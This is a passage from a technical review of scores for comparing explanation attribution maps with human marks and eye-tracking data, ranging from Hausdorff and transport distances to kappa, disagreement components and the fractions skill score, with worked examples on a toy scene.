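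In the example scene, no cell is further from the marks than the stray one, so a map that highlights the entire image has the same Hausdorff distance, 14.14, as the stray-cell map, which is correct in 399 of 400 cells. A map that highlights only the cell at row 10 and column 10, near the centre of the image, has a lower distance of 9.90. That cell is unmarked, but no other cell is very far from it. Researchers who use the Hausdorff distance should therefore report the distance for a single central cell as a baseline.

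Average distances are less sensitive to stray pixels, but noise can improve them. If the one-region map also highlighted one wrong cell at row 13 and column 13, near the second person, its average distance over all cells would fall from 1.34 to 0.44. Aydin and colleagues found that even the balanced distance could improve when they scattered single wrong voxels (the three-dimensional equivalent of pixels) throughout a vessel image. This happened because some of the voxels landed near vessels that the outline had missed.

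The Hausdorff distance can also change greatly with the cut-off. Suppose a map has the value 1 in all 20 marked cells and 0.1 in the stray cell. A cut-off of 0.05 gives a Hausdorff distance of 14.14, and a cut-off of 0.2 gives 0. Of the scores Karagoz and colleagues compared in their experiments, the Hausdorff distance was the most sensitive to the cut-off. Taha and Hanbury (2015), in *Metrics for evaluating 3D medical image segmentation*, call thresholding a workaround for graded segmentations and prefer scores that use the graded values directly.

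### A soft directed distance

Karagoz and colleagues propose such a score for attribution maps. With a(i) for the attribution of pixel i,

soft directed distance = (1/|G|) × sum over g in G of (sum over i of a(i) × d(g, i)).

They describe it as a measure of how well the attribution covers the marked region. The formula doesn't support this description. Changing the order of the sums gives

soft directed distance = sum over i of a(i) × c(i),

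where c(i) is the mean distance from pixel i to all the marked pixels. The values c(i) depend only on the marks. If the map adds up to 1, the score is a weighted average of the c(i), with the attribution as weights. A weighted average is lowest when all the weight is on the smallest value, so the best possible map puts all its attribution on the one pixel with the lowest mean distance to the marks.

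Relevance mass also gives a perfect score to a map that highlights only one marked pixel, but a map that covers the marked region evenly scores just as well. The soft directed distance gives the even map a worse score than the single-pixel map, as the example scene shows when each map adds up to 1.

| Map | Soft directed distance |
|---|---|
| Single cell at row 5, column 5 | 4.24 |
| One-region map | 4.73 |
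| Exact copy of the marked region | 6.31 |
| Stray-cell map | 6.76 |
| Shifted map | 8.01 |
| Blurred map | 8.40 |

The exact copy scores worse than a map that misses the second person, and both score worse than a single cell. A cell in the near person is on average 4.73 cells from the marked cells, most of which are close by. A cell in the far person is on average 12.65 cells from them, so any attribution there makes the score worse. The score is therefore most misleading when the evidence is in several places, which is also when coverage matters most.

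An exact copy doesn't reach 0 even when there is only one region. An exact copy of the large block alone scores 2.01, while a single cell next to the centre scores 1.59.

The score also depends on how the map is scaled. If the map isn't divided by its total, the score grows with the amount of attribution, and a blank map gets 0, the best possible score. With min-max scaling, the strongest pixel always has the value 1, so the best-scoring map is again a single pixel.

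The formula omits both operations that define the Hausdorff distance, finding the nearest cell and taking the maximum. Restoring the nearest-cell search would help, because if c(i) were the distance from pixel i to the nearest marked pixel, every map with all its attribution inside the marked region would score 0, and attribution outside would raise the score more the further away it was. The score would still not measure coverage, because no weighted average of fixed pixel values can. Earth mover's distance does measure coverage, because it reaches 0 only when the attribution has the same distribution as the marks.

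### When to use a distance

A distance metric is a good choice when a near miss is much less serious than a distant one. A radiologist will probably still find a nodule if the map points 5 millimetres to the side of it, but not if the map points to the other lung. Dice can be 0 in both cases. Taha and Hanbury note that when objects are very small, their position may matter more than their size or outline.

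The best evidence for using average distances comes from thin structures. *An evaluation of performance measures for arterial brain vessel segmentation* compared 22 scores with visual ratings of 2,984 simulated vessel outlines. The balanced average Hausdorff distance agreed best with the ratings, followed by the ordinary average Hausdorff distance. Dice came seventh and HD95 twentieth.

Two of the simulated errors show why. One outline left out many small vessels, and another had a slightly wrong edge along a large artery. Their Dice scores were almost the same (0.960 and 0.963), but their balanced distances were 0.65 and 0.039. But these were nearly complete outlines of connected vessels, so the ranking of the scores may not hold for scattered attribution maps.

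The maps should therefore be compact, or at least have few isolated pixels. Taha and Hanbury advise against the ordinary Hausdorff distance when outliers are likely, and recommend a percentile or an average instead. Distances are also hard to interpret when they are smaller than a map's grid cells. The cells of a typical Grad-CAM map are 32 pixels wide, so a distance of 20 pixels may reflect only the position of the grid.

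Distances are a poor measure of how much a missing region matters. The one-region map scores 14.14 only because the two people stand far apart. If the second person stood close to the first, at rows and columns 8–9, the map would score 4.24, even though it would be just as useless for telling whether the two are looking at each other.

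## Correlation, shared mass and transport between graded maps

Most agreement scores treat human evidence as a yes or no for each pixel, but some evidence is graded. An eye tracker records where people look in a photograph and for how long, and outlines from several annotators can be added up to show how many of them marked each pixel. The usual statistics for such maps come from research on predicting where people look. *What do different evaluation metrics tell us about saliency models?* (Bylinskii, Judd and colleagues, 2016) analysed eight of them on eye-tracking data, and recent studies of attribution maps still use the same set.

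### Marks from many people

*Quantitative Evaluation of Machine Learning Explanations* (Mohseni, Block and Ragan, 2021) introduces a benchmark of 1,100 photographs with graded marks, made much like Mohseni and Ragan's weighted masks. Ten people recruited online marked each photograph, and the researchers trimmed the marked areas to the object's exact outline.

The graded marks showed differences within an object that a single outline misses. In living things, annotators chose the face more often than the rest of the body. Suppose a cat's face covers 20 pixels that all ten annotators chose, and its body covers 80 pixels that only one chose. The face then holds 71% of the total weight. On shared mass, a score defined below, a map of the face alone gets 0.71 and a map that covers the whole cat evenly gets 0.49. If a plain silhouette replaces the graded marks, the face map gets 0.20 and the whole-cat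 map gets 1.

Mohseni and colleagues also asked 200 people to rate Grad-CAM maps for 100 photographs of cats and dogs from 1 to 10. Scores based on the graded marks matched these ratings better than scores based on the single outline, with correlations of 0.43 and 0.27. Neither matched them closely, and the test covered only two kinds of animal.

Raters were harsher on maps that missed part of the animal than on maps that included background. Nobody rated any map below 3, although several had scores below 0.3 against both kinds of marks. Those maps highlighted only one animal in photographs that contained more than one target animal.

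This benchmark scored maps by mean absolute error, the average absolute difference between the map and the marks over all pixels. This measure works poorly when the evidence covers few pixels. In the example scene, a blank map differs from the marks in 20 of 400 cells, an error of 0.05. The shifted map has an error of 0.10 and the blurred map 0.20, so both score worse than the blank map.

Middling values in graded marks are also ambiguous. If five of ten people marked a pixel, it may be moderately important to everyone, or essential to half of them and irrelevant to the rest.

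### Correlation and scanpath saliency

Pearson correlation measures how closely two maps follow a straight-line relationship. With a(i) for the attribution of pixel i and h(i) for its value in the human map,

correlation = average over i of [(a(i) − mean of a) / (SD of a)] × [(h(i) − mean of h) / (SD of h)],

where SD is the standard deviation. It runs from −1 to 1, with 0 for no linear relationship. Exchanging the two maps doesn't change the result, so correlation alone can't show whether a low score comes from missed evidence or from extra highlights.

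Adding a constant to every attribution value, or multiplying all of them by a positive constant, does not change the correlation. This avoids having to choose a scale, but it also means that correlation does not measure contrast. The nearly uniform map with 1.01 in the marked cells and 1.00 elsewhere has a correlation of 1 with the marks. The spatial efficiency and structural similarity measures add terms that respond to differences in contrast. Spearman correlation replaces the values with their ranks, which discards even more information about their size.

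Normalised scanpath saliency (NSS) works directly with the points where people's eyes came to rest, called fixations:

NSS = average over fixated pixels of (a(i) − mean of a) / (SD of a).

A score of 1 means that people looked at places where the map was, on average, one standard deviation above its mean, and a score of 0 is chance level. High values away from the fixations lower the score because they raise the mean and the standard deviation.

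Bylinskii and colleagues describe NSS as an approximation to correlation, and for yes-or-no marks the link is exact. If s is the area share of the marked region, then

correlation = NSS × √(s / (1 − s)).

The two scores therefore always rank maps of the same image in the same order. Their averages over many images can disagree, because the highest possible NSS is √((1 − s) / s), where s is the share of the image that the marks cover. This maximum is 4.36 when the marks cover 5% of the image and 2.13 when they cover 18%, so images with small targets have more influence on a mean NSS.

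### Shared mass and Kullback-Leibler divergence

The next two scores first divide each map by its total. Let p(i) be the resulting share of attribution at pixel i, and q(i) the share of human evidence there. Shared mass, which many papers call similarity or SIM, is

shared mass = sum over i of min(p(i), q(i)).

Shared mass is 1 for identical maps and 0 for maps that don't overlap. Bylinskii and colleagues found it more sensitive to missed evidence than to false highlights. The formula treats the two maps alike, so the difference must come from dividing each map by its total. If a map misses a fraction f of the evidence, its shared mass is 1 − f. If it covers all the evidence in the right proportions but adds false attribution equal to f times the correct amount, its shared mass is 1 / (1 + f). With f = 0.5, the scores are 0.50 and 0.67.

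For the same reason, the score depends on blur. When Bylinskii and colleagues compared artificial maps, a prediction in exactly the right place reached the maximum score only if its blur matched that of the human map. Shared mass fell faster than the other scores as the two blur widths diverged. Researchers choose the blur when they turn fixations into a smooth map, so their choice partly determines which attribution methods score well.

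Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence measures how much information is lost when the attribution map stands in for the human one:

KL = sum over i of q(i) × ln(q(i) / p(i)).

A lower divergence is better, and 0 means that the maps are identical. If the attribution is zero anywhere that people marked, the ratio has a zero in the denominator and the divergence is infinite. Software avoids this by adding a small constant to p(i), but the size of the constant can change the ranking. With the MIT Saliency Benchmark's constant, about 2 × 10⁻¹⁶, the one-region map gets 6.43 and the blurred map gets 1.61. With a constant of 0.001, the order reverses, and they get 0.59 and 1.51.

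This severity suits a model that predicts fixation probability, because a zero then means that nobody will ever look there. A zero in an attribution map means only that the method found no contribution, so KL divergence is a poor fit for sparse maps.

### Area under the ROC curve

The ROC curve plots the share of fixated pixels that a map highlights against the share of other pixels it highlights, at every possible cut-off. The area under the curve, or AUC, equals the probability that a randomly chosen fixated pixel has a higher value than a randomly chosen other pixel, with ties counted as half. Chance level is 0.5 and the maximum is 1.

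AUC depends only on the order of the values, so the nearly uniform map scores 1. False highlights also lower AUC only slightly when the evidence covers a small part of the grid. The blurred map's 80 wrongly highlighted cells are 21% of the 380 unmarked ones, and its AUC is 0.895, almost the same as the one-region map's 0.900. On a grid of 40 by 40 cells with the same highlights and marks, the blurred map's AUC would rise to 0.975, while the one-region map's would stay at 0.900.

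To compute AUC or NSS against a graded human map, researchers need a cut-off to decide which pixels count as fixated. *GLIMPSE* (2025), which averages the attention maps of at least three people per question, computes NSS on the top 5% of pixels, so the other 95% of the human map matters only as background.

### Earth mover's distance

Earth mover's distance, or transport distance, is the least work needed to rearrange one map into the other. If f(i, j) is the amount moved from pixel i to pixel j, and d(i, j) is the distance between them,

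earth mover's distance = smallest possible sum over i and j of f(i, j) × d(i, j),

where the amounts leaving pixel i add up to p(i) and the amounts arriving at pixel j add up to q(j). The result is an average distance travelled, in pixels or cells.

For the shifted map, moving everything four columns to the left gives a transport distance of exactly 4. No plan gives a smaller one, because the average column of the attribution has to change by 4. For the one-region map, a fifth of the attribution has to move from the near person to the far one. The centres of the two blocks are 15.6 cells apart, so the transport distance is about 0.2 × 15.6 = 3.1.

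Earth mover's distance therefore ranks a map that shows both people slightly out of place below a map that omits one of them. A shift of three columns would have reversed the order. If each person had half of the total marked weight, omitting the far one would give a distance of about 7.8.

Bylinskii and colleagues warn that when people looked at several places, this score can favour a prediction that falls between them over one that captures only some of them. Suppose the evidence is three equal spots at the corners of a triangle with sides of 10 cells. A map that marks only one corner has to move two thirds of its attribution 10 cells, which is 6.7 cells averaged over the whole map. A map that marks only the empty centre has to move all of its attribution 5.8 cells, so it scores better.

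The calculation is slow because it involves the whole map at once. Bylinskii and colleagues shrank both maps to 1/32 of their size first, which removes small displacements.

*The effect of whitening on explanation performance* (2026) and *Minimizing False-Positive Attributions in Explanations of Non-Linear Models* (2025) score explanations against known evidence and divide the earth mover's distance by the largest distance between any two pixels. In the example scene, this gives 0.15 for the shifted map and 0.12 for the one-region map. Earth mover's distance penalises maps of models that use only some of the important pixels, so the 2025 paper adds another score, equal to 1 minus relevance mass, to avoid this.

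### Six scores for the example scene

The table gives all six scores, with the marked cells used as fixations and no constant added to KL divergence. Lower scores are better in the last two columns.

| Map | Correlation | NSS | Shared mass | AUC | KL divergence | Earth mover's distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One-region map | 0.890 | 3.88 | 0.80 | 0.900 | infinite | 3.11 |
| Shifted map | −0.053 | −0.23 | 0 | 0.474 | infinite | 4.00 |
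| Stray-cell map | 0.975 | 4.25 | 0.95 | 0.999 | 0.05 | 0.75 |
| Blurred map | 0.397 | 1.73 | 0.20 | 0.895 | 1.61 | 3.45 |

The stray-cell map ranks first on every score. Only KL divergence ranks the blurred map above the one-region map, because it is the only one of the six scores that penalizes missing a region completely more than any amount of blur. But it can't distinguish the one-region map from the shifted map, and it ranks a completely uniform map, with a divergence of 3.00, above both.

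Here, correlation and shared mass trade off missed cells against extra cells in almost the same way. Leaving out 4 of the 20 marked cells lowers correlation to 0.890 and shared mass to 0.80, and adding 5 unmarked cells to a perfect map lowers them to 0.889 and 0.80. Shared mass is more sensitive to missed evidence only in comparison with scores that do not penalize omissions, or on maps with graded values.

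### How the scores behave on eye-tracking data

Bylinskii and colleagues used 300 photographs, each viewed for two seconds by 39 people. They scored several simple predictions that don't model the photograph, along with the gaze of a single person. The first row below is their estimate of the best achievable score, which they made by comparing increasingly large groups of viewers.

| Prediction | Shared mass | Correlation | NSS | AUC | Shuffled AUC | KL | Earth mover's distance |
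|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unlimited viewers | 1.00 | 1.00 | 3.29 | 0.92 | 0.81 | 0 | 0 |
| One other viewer | 0.38 | 0.53 | 1.65 | 0.80 | 0.64 | 6.19 | 3.48 |
| Blob at the centre | 0.45 | 0.38 | 0.92 | 0.78 | 0.51 | 1.24 | 3.72 |
| Gaze from another photograph | 0.34 | 0.20 | 0.49 | 0.68 | 0.50 | 6.12 | 4.59 |
| Uniform map | 0.33 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 2.09 | 6.35 |

The central blob does well because photographers tend to put their subject in the middle and viewers tend to look there. On shared mass and KL divergence, it beats a real person's gaze, whose few fixations leave most of the image empty. Raw scores are therefore hard to interpret without such baselines. On these photographs, for example, a uniform map achieves a shared mass of 0.33, so that score does not indicate partial success.

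Shuffled AUC corrects for the central tendency by comparing the fixated pixels with places where people looked in other photographs. Most of those places are near the centre, so the central blob scores no better than chance. However, the correction also lowers the score of a map that correctly highlights a subject in the middle. Information gain, the eighth score in the analysis, measures how much better a map predicts the fixations than the central blob does.

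To test sensitivity to missed evidence, Bylinskii and colleagues set a random selection of the human map's above-average pixels to zero and scored the result against the original map. The table shows the loss in score as a percentage of the gap between the best achievable score and that of a uniform map.

| Score | 25% removed | 50% removed | 75% removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earth mover's distance | 2% | 3% | 17% |
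| Correlation | 15% | 30% | 50% |
| NSS | 19% | 34% | 52% |
| AUC | 17% | 36% | 60% |
| Shared mass | 33% | 61% | 82% |
| KL divergence | 122% | 270% | 391% |

With only a quarter of the pixels missing, KL divergence already gives the map a worse score than a uniform one. Earth mover's distance hardly changes, because the missing pixels were scattered and attribution from their neighbours had to move only a short distance to fill the gaps. This result may not hold when a whole region is missing, because the attribution then has to come from far away.

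Bylinskii and colleagues recommend correlation or NSS for benchmarks whose maps aren't meant as probabilities, and consider one of them enough. The same advice suits most attribution maps, though neither score distinguishes a map that narrowly misses the marked evidence from one that misses it by a wide margin.

### Attribution maps compared with gaze

*There is More to Attention* (Ayyar, Benois-Pineau and Zemmari, 2025) compared seven explanation methods for vision transformers with human attention. On 1,000 photographs where people had used a mouse to show what they were looking at, a form of layer-wise relevance propagation tied for the highest shared mass (0.716) and had a correlation of 0.67, but its AUC (0.494) and NSS (−0.05) were slightly worse than chance.

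The scores contradict each other because they use different pixels. Ayyar and colleagues computed AUC and NSS on the top 5% of the human map, and the other two scores on all of it. The attribution maps apparently followed the broad distribution of human attention but were no stronger than average at its peaks. Ayyar and colleagues attribute the low AUC and NSS to photographs with several objects, since these scores were higher on a set of photographs of single buildings.

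*Bridging Human and Model Attention* (Stefani, Parpaiola and colleagues, 2026) compared maps from three families of image classifiers with human gaze, using correlation, a chi-square similarity and a similarity based on Jensen-Shannon divergence, a symmetric version of KL divergence that is always finite. On natural images, maps from Vision Mamba, a recent type of network, overlapped almost completely with the areas people looked at, but their correlation with gaze was close to zero. A map that spreads some attribution nearly everywhere can produce this combination.

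A study that reports several scores still needs a baseline. *Comparing Human Gaze and Vision-Language Model Attention in Safety-Relevant Environments* (2026) compares risk heat maps from GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, with average human gaze. It reports an AUC of 0.81, an NSS of 0.99, a correlation of 0.52 and a KL divergence of 1.77, and calls this a meaningful level of alignment. But the central blob in the eye-tracking study scored 0.78, 0.92, 0.38 and 1.24 on the same metrics. The photographs and tasks differ, so the scores aren't strictly comparable. Still, they show why such a study needs a centre-blob control on its own images.

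Comparing a model's score with the agreement between people can also mislead. Christian, Haputhanthri and colleagues (2026), in *Attention Alignment Between Humans and Vision-Language Models*, recorded the gaze of 49 people and correlated it with the attention weights of four captioning models. These weights are internal quantities, not attributions, but the scoring problem is the same. On one of the two tasks, the best model had a Spearman correlation of 0.24 with individual viewers. Pairs of viewers had a correlation of only 0.27, so the researchers report that the model reached 89% of the human upper bound.

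However, the agreement between two people isn't really an upper bound, because one person's gaze is sparse and partly accidental. A smooth average over many people would normally predict a new viewer's gaze better than any single person's gaze does. The models that scored highest also had the most diffuse attention, and their maps changed less between the two tasks than people's gaze did. A map can therefore come close to this level of agreement by being smooth, without reflecting what people look for in a particular task.

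Some researchers use the same scores with a reference that doesn't come from people. In *Evaluating Post-hoc Interpretability with Intrinsic Interpretability*, Amorim, Abreu and colleagues (2023) used ten of these scores to compare attribution maps for images of lymph node tissue with maps from ProtoPNet, a network designed to explain itself by comparing parts of an image with learned examples. Occlusion and SmoothGrad, a gradient method, matched ProtoPNet's maps best. But ProtoPNet was separate from the classifiers being tested, so a close match doesn't show that a map is faithful to the classifier.

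On the bird silhouettes of Miró-Nicolau and colleagues, LIME had the best KL divergence of the six methods, 1.22 against 1.55 for the runner-up, despite its low shared mass. LIME scores whole segments, which probably leaves few parts of the bird at zero. Miró-Nicolau and colleagues say the gradient methods had near-chance AUC because the metric penalises maps that concentrate on the centre. According to Bylinskii and colleagues, only shuffled AUC has that penalty. The bird experiment used a version of AUC that draws its comparison points from the whole image, so the low scores must have another cause.

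## Map-comparison statistics from remote sensing and weather forecasting

Remote-sensing researchers label each pixel of a satellite image as forest, water, city or another type of land cover, then check the labels against reference data. Weather forecasters compare the area where a model predicted rain with the area where rain fell. Comparing a thresholded attribution map T with a marked region G is a similar task, with "evidence" and "not evidence" as the two categories. Some of the statistics from these fields separate kinds of error that Dice combines, and others give credit for near misses.

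Few published studies seem to use these statistics on attribution maps. Adebayo and colleagues used structural similarity in their randomisation experiments, but to compare attribution maps with each other, not with human marks. For the other statistics, conclusions about attribution maps are inferences from the formulas and from results on land cover and rain.

### Overall agreement and kappa

Overall agreement, also called accuracy or percent correct, is the share of all N pixels on which the map and the marks agree:

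overall agreement = (TP + TN) / N.

When the marked evidence covers only a small part of the map, most of the overall agreement comes from empty background. For yes-or-no maps, overall agreement equals 1 minus the mean absolute error, so it also ranks a blank map above the shifted and blurred maps.

Cohen's kappa tries to correct for this by subtracting the agreement expected by chance. With A for overall agreement and E for expected agreement,

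kappa = (A − E) / (1 − E).

The expected agreement is what would result if the map and the marks kept their sizes but their cells were scattered at random:

E = (|T|/N) × (|G|/N) + (1 − |T|/N) × (1 − |G|/N).

The blurred map highlights 25% of the cells and people marked 5%, so E = 0.25 × 0.05 + 0.75 × 0.95 = 0.725. Its overall agreement is 0.80, which gives a kappa of 0.075 / 0.275 = 0.27.

| Map | Overall agreement | Expected agreement | Kappa |
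|---|---|---|---|
| One-region map | 99% | 91.4% | 0.88 |
| Shifted map | 90% | 90.5% | −0.05 |
| Stray-cell map | 99.75% | 90.3% | 0.97 |
| Blurred map | 80% | 72.5% | 0.27 |
| Blank map | 95% | 95% | 0 |

Overall agreement ranks the shifted map above the blurred one, but kappa ranks the blurred map higher. In *Best Practices for Classification Accuracy Metrics*, Pontius shows the same reversal with two land-cover maps. There too, a map with only one category has a higher percent correct than the winner.

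The kappa values are close to the Dice scores of the same maps (0.89, 0, 0.98 and 0.33). For two categories, kappa can be written as

kappa = 2(TP × TN − FP × FN) / [(TP + FP)(FP + TN) + (TP + FN)(FN + TN)].

If the empty background grows while everything else stays the same, TN becomes much larger than the other counts, and kappa approaches 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN), which is Dice. On a 40 by 40 grid, the blurred map's kappa would already be 0.32. Kappa therefore adds little to Dice when the marked regions are small.

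### The case against kappa

Kappa came into remote sensing in the early 1980s and became a standard part of accuracy reports. Pontius and Millones (2011), in *Death to Kappa*, recommend that the profession abandon it. They examined five versions of kappa, including some that Pontius had derived himself, and called them useless, misleading or flawed for the practical applications they had seen. They object mainly to using randomness as a baseline. They also object that kappa mixes two errors with different causes: highlighting the wrong amount and highlighting the wrong places.

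Researchers had already tried to repair this second fault within kappa. Pontius (2000) proposed separate kappas for quantity and location, and Visser (2004), in *The MAP COMPARISON KIT*, describes a version that splits kappa into two factors. Let M be the highest overall agreement that two maps of the given sizes could reach. Then

K-location = (A − E) / (M − E),

K-histo = (M − E) / (1 − E),

and their product is kappa. K-histo depends only on the sizes, and K-location measures how well the places match, given those sizes.

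The split can show whether a model's errors are in amount or location. In a simulation of land use in Dublin, kappa for roads and railways was 0.43, with a K-location of 0.82 and a K-histo of 0.53. Much of the error was in the amount, because the model had not predicted a motorway. For the densest housing, kappa was 0.78 and K-histo was 1.00, so the model had the right amount but put some of it in the wrong places. Among the four attribution maps of the example scene, K-location is 1 for all but the shifted map, where it equals kappa. It is undefined for the blank map, because the formula gives 0/0.

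Pontius and Millones seem to have drawn little direct rebuttal. The usual arguments for kappa predate their work, and Foody (2020) rejects seven of them in *Explaining the unsuitability of the kappa coefficient in the assessment and comparison*. Some are false, such as the claim that kappa doesn't depend on how common a category is. Others are true of simpler measures too. For example, researchers can estimate a margin of error for overall agreement as well as for kappa.

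Foody also shows that when 95% of pixels are correct, kappa can be anywhere from −0.026 to 0.900. It is lowest when one of the two categories covers 2.5% of the pixels and the map misses all of them, while assigning that category to an equal number of other pixels. It is highest when the two categories are nearly equal in size.

Another of Foody's examples has 1,000 pixels, 42 of them in the category of interest. The map correctly includes 40 of these and wrongly includes 47 others, so about 95% of the pixels in each category are labelled correctly. Kappa is only 0.59, rated "moderate" on a popular scale, which Foody considers misleading for such an accurate map. For an attribution map, however, a middling score would seem fair, since more than half of the highlighted pixels would be wrong. Dice is similar to kappa here, at 0.62.

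Foody's most basic objection to kappa is that a measure of accuracy should not correct for chance, because a lucky guess is as useful to the user of a land-cover map as any other correct label. This objection applies only partly to attribution maps, because researchers who compare attribution methods need a baseline to tell whether a method does better than a trivial map. But kappa's baseline is weak, because random scattering ignores the tendency of objects to lie near the centre of a photograph. A central blob can get a positive kappa without any information from the model.

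Criticism of kappa has had limited effect. Pontius, Francis and Millones (2025), in *A call to interpret disagreement components during classification assessment*, reviewed 200 articles that cited the 2011 paper, which recommended dropping kappa and reporting the two kinds of disagreement separately. A quarter of the articles did both, a quarter only dropped kappa, a quarter only reported the two kinds of disagreement, and a quarter did neither, so half still used kappa. According to Pontius's slides, one article cited the 2011 paper for the statement that kappa "has proved to be an excellent statistical parameter".

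Pontius and colleagues also criticise authors who use an arbitrary threshold to declare their results acceptable. Foody is less strict and accepts a target if researchers set it in advance for a particular purpose. Both positions count against calling an attribution map good just because its kappa or Dice exceeds a general standard.

### Quantity and allocation disagreement

The two components that Pontius and Millones recommend are simple to compute for a map with two categories. Quantity disagreement measures how far the map is from highlighting the right number of pixels, and allocation disagreement measures how many errors remain that better placement could remove:

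quantity disagreement = |FP − FN| / N,

allocation disagreement = 2 × min(FP, FN) / N.

Quantity disagreement and allocation disagreement add up to (FP + FN) / N, the share of cells on which the map and the marks disagree. If a map of the 400-cell example scene has 10 false positives and 4 false negatives, moving four of the wrongly highlighted cells onto the four missed ones would correct 8 errors, so allocation disagreement is 8/400, or 2%. The other 6 false positives are surplus, so quantity disagreement is 6/400, or 1.5%.

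Dice has the same errors in its formula, since

1 − Dice = (FP + FN) / (|T| + |G|).

The numerator splits into |FP − FN| and 2 × min(FP, FN), so the loss in Dice can be divided into parts due to quantity and allocation, respectively. The only difference is that the loss in Dice has |T| + |G| as its denominator instead of N.

| Map | Quantity disagreement | Allocation disagreement | Dice lost to quantity | Dice lost to allocation |
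|---|---|---|---|---|
| One-region map | 1% | 0% | 0.11 | 0 |
| Shifted map | 0% | 10% | 0 | 1 |
| Stray-cell map | 0.25% | 0% | 0.02 | 0 |
| Blurred map | 20% | 0% | 0.67 | 0 |

This division seems more useful for attribution maps than percentages of the whole image, which shrink when the image has more background. It also shows what is wrong with each map more clearly than Dice alone. The shifted map highlights the right amount in the wrong places, while the blurred map covers the right places but also too much of the area around them.

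Misalignment between two maps can produce allocation disagreement even if their content is correct. Pontius, in *Component intensities to relate difference by category with difference overall*, compares maps of a marsh in Massachusetts from 2005 and 2013. Drainage ditches appear to have moved south between the two dates, perhaps because the images were misaligned. One kind of grass therefore seems to replace another on one side of each ditch, and the reverse on the other. Allocation disagreement without quantity disagreement would be a reason to check an attribution map for misalignment.

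With three or more categories, Pontius divides allocation disagreement into "exchange" and "shift". Exchange covers errors in which two categories trade places, and shift covers the rest, as when A is mistaken for B, B for C and C for A. With two categories, all allocation disagreement is exchange. The division could be useful if people marked evidence both for and against an answer. A map that mistook one for the other in both directions would have a large exchange between those two categories, which would distinguish errors of sign from errors of location.

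Quantity disagreement depends heavily on the cut-off. Suppose the blurred map had the value 1 in the marked cells and 0.5 in the surrounding ones. A cut-off of 0.4 would give a quantity disagreement of 20%, and a cut-off of 0.6 would give none. If a researcher always keeps as many pixels as people marked, quantity disagreement is zero for every method, and allocation disagreement contains the same information as relevance rank accuracy. Unless the attribution method itself outputs a region, the amount a map highlights is therefore a result of the researcher's cut-off and not a property of the method.

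Quantity disagreement also has no sign. The one-region map highlights too little and the blurred map too much, but the formula treats them alike, so researchers should report whether there are more false positives or false negatives. Omitting a whole person counts as quantity disagreement, with no allocation disagreement, because the components don't distinguish between separate regions.

Neither component depends on distance, so the shifted map would have an allocation disagreement of 10% even if its blocks were on the other side of the image. Pontius reports that most of the error in a model of land-use change in the United States came from predicting change no more than 4 kilometres from where it occurred. Researchers need a statistic that includes neighbouring cells to find this out.

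### Fuzzy kappa

Fuzzy kappa gives partial credit when a matching category lies nearby. The method that Visser describes works in four steps.

1. For each cell, take the category in the first map and find the nearest cell of that category in the second map. If the cell itself matches, the credit is 1. Otherwise the credit falls with distance, for example by half for every two cells.
2. Do the same with the maps exchanged.
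3. Keep the lower of the two credits as the cell's similarity.
4. Average the similarities over all cells and correct the average for chance, as in ordinary kappa.

In the shifted map, 40 cells disagree with the marks. If credit halves every two cells, a wrong cell directly beside a match gets 0.71 and one four cells away gets 0.25. The 40 cells receive 0.42 on average, which raises the map's agreement from 90% to 94.2%. That is still below the blank map, which stays at 95% because it has no highlighted cells to provide partial credit. If credit halves every four cells, the shifted map reaches 96.4%, above the blank map. Which map scores higher therefore depends on how fast credit declines, and researchers have to choose that rate.

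*The MAP COMPARISON KIT* demonstrates the method on a children's puzzle with 15 differences between two drawings. The researchers moved the second drawing a few cells to the left. Ordinary cell-by-cell comparison highlighted nearly every outline and hid about five of the differences. When any match within two cells received full credit, the outlines disappeared and only the 15 differences remained. A similar rule could remove small displacements from the comparison when an attribution map has a known alignment error or a coarse grid. Full credit within four cells would give the shifted map a perfect score.

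The Dublin simulation shows why even fuzzy kappa needs a baseline. The model's map for 1998 had a fuzzy kappa of 0.91 against the real land use of that year. The real map from 1988, unchanged, scored 0.90, so the model's high score mostly reflected how little the city had changed. An attribution map can similarly score well because the evidence is in a predictable place.

Fuzzy kappa's original chance correction is biased because it assumes that each category is scattered at random, without spatial autocorrelation (the tendency of neighbouring cells to be alike). If 20 highlighted cells were scattered over the example scene, about two thirds of all cells would have one within two rows and two columns. When the 20 cells form two blocks, as the marks do, only a quarter of all cells have one that close. Random near matches are therefore rarer for clustered regions than the correction assumes,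 so it subtracts too much. As a result, maps with considerable agreement can get a negative score.

A 2009 version accounts for the clustering, so unrelated maps have an expected score of zero. This version should suit attribution maps better, because class-activation maps and objects in photographs are both strongly clustered. The original would probably favor methods that produce scattered dots over methods that produce compact maps.

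### The fractions skill score

Forecasters call an especially harsh form of the near-miss problem the double penalty. If a model predicts a shower 10 kilometres too far east, a cell-by-cell score penalises it once for the rain that didn't fall and again for the rain it missed. It penalises a forecast of no rain only once. The double penalty is also why the shifted map has lower overall agreement than the blank map.

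The fractions skill score, which Roberts and Lean introduced in 2008, compares neighbourhoods instead of single cells. Place a square window, w cells wide, around each cell i. Let t(i) be the fraction of cells in the window that the map highlights, and g(i) the fraction that people marked. Then

FSS = 1 − [sum of (t(i) − g(i))²] / [sum of t(i)² + sum of g(i)²].

The score runs from 0 to 1, and higher is better. Expanding the square gives an equivalent form,

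FSS = 2 × [sum of t(i) × g(i)] / [sum of t(i)² + sum of g(i)²].

With a window of one cell, t(i) and g(i) are each 0 or 1. Their product is 1 only for true positives, so the products sum to TP. Squaring doesn't change 0 or 1, so the sums in the denominator are |T| and |G|. The score is therefore 2TP / (|T| + |G|), which is Dice. The fractions skill score is a form of Dice that becomes more tolerant of displacement as the window grows.

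*How to derive skill from the Fractions Skill Score* (Antonio and Aitchison, 2023) gives the formula FSS = 1 − d/w for narrow vertical bands displaced by d cells, when the window width w is greater than d. The table shows the scores for the example scene. The last row is the score from the paper's formula for a random scatter of cells with the same density as the marks.

| Map | 1 cell | 3 cells | 5 cells | 7 cells | 9 cells |
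|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One-region map | 0.89 | 0.94 | 0.96 | 0.96 | 0.97 |
| Shifted map | 0 | 0.12 | 0.32 | 0.50 | 0.60 |
| Stray-cell map | 0.98 | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| Blurred map | 0.33 | 0.42 | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.44 |
| Random scatter | 0.05 | 0.14 | 0.25 | 0.36 | 0.44 |

The shifted map's score rises from 0 and overtakes the blurred map's at a window of seven cells. The curve is more informative than any single value because the window size at which a map starts to score well shows roughly how far its regions are out of place. A map with its blocks on the far side of the image would score low until the window was much larger.

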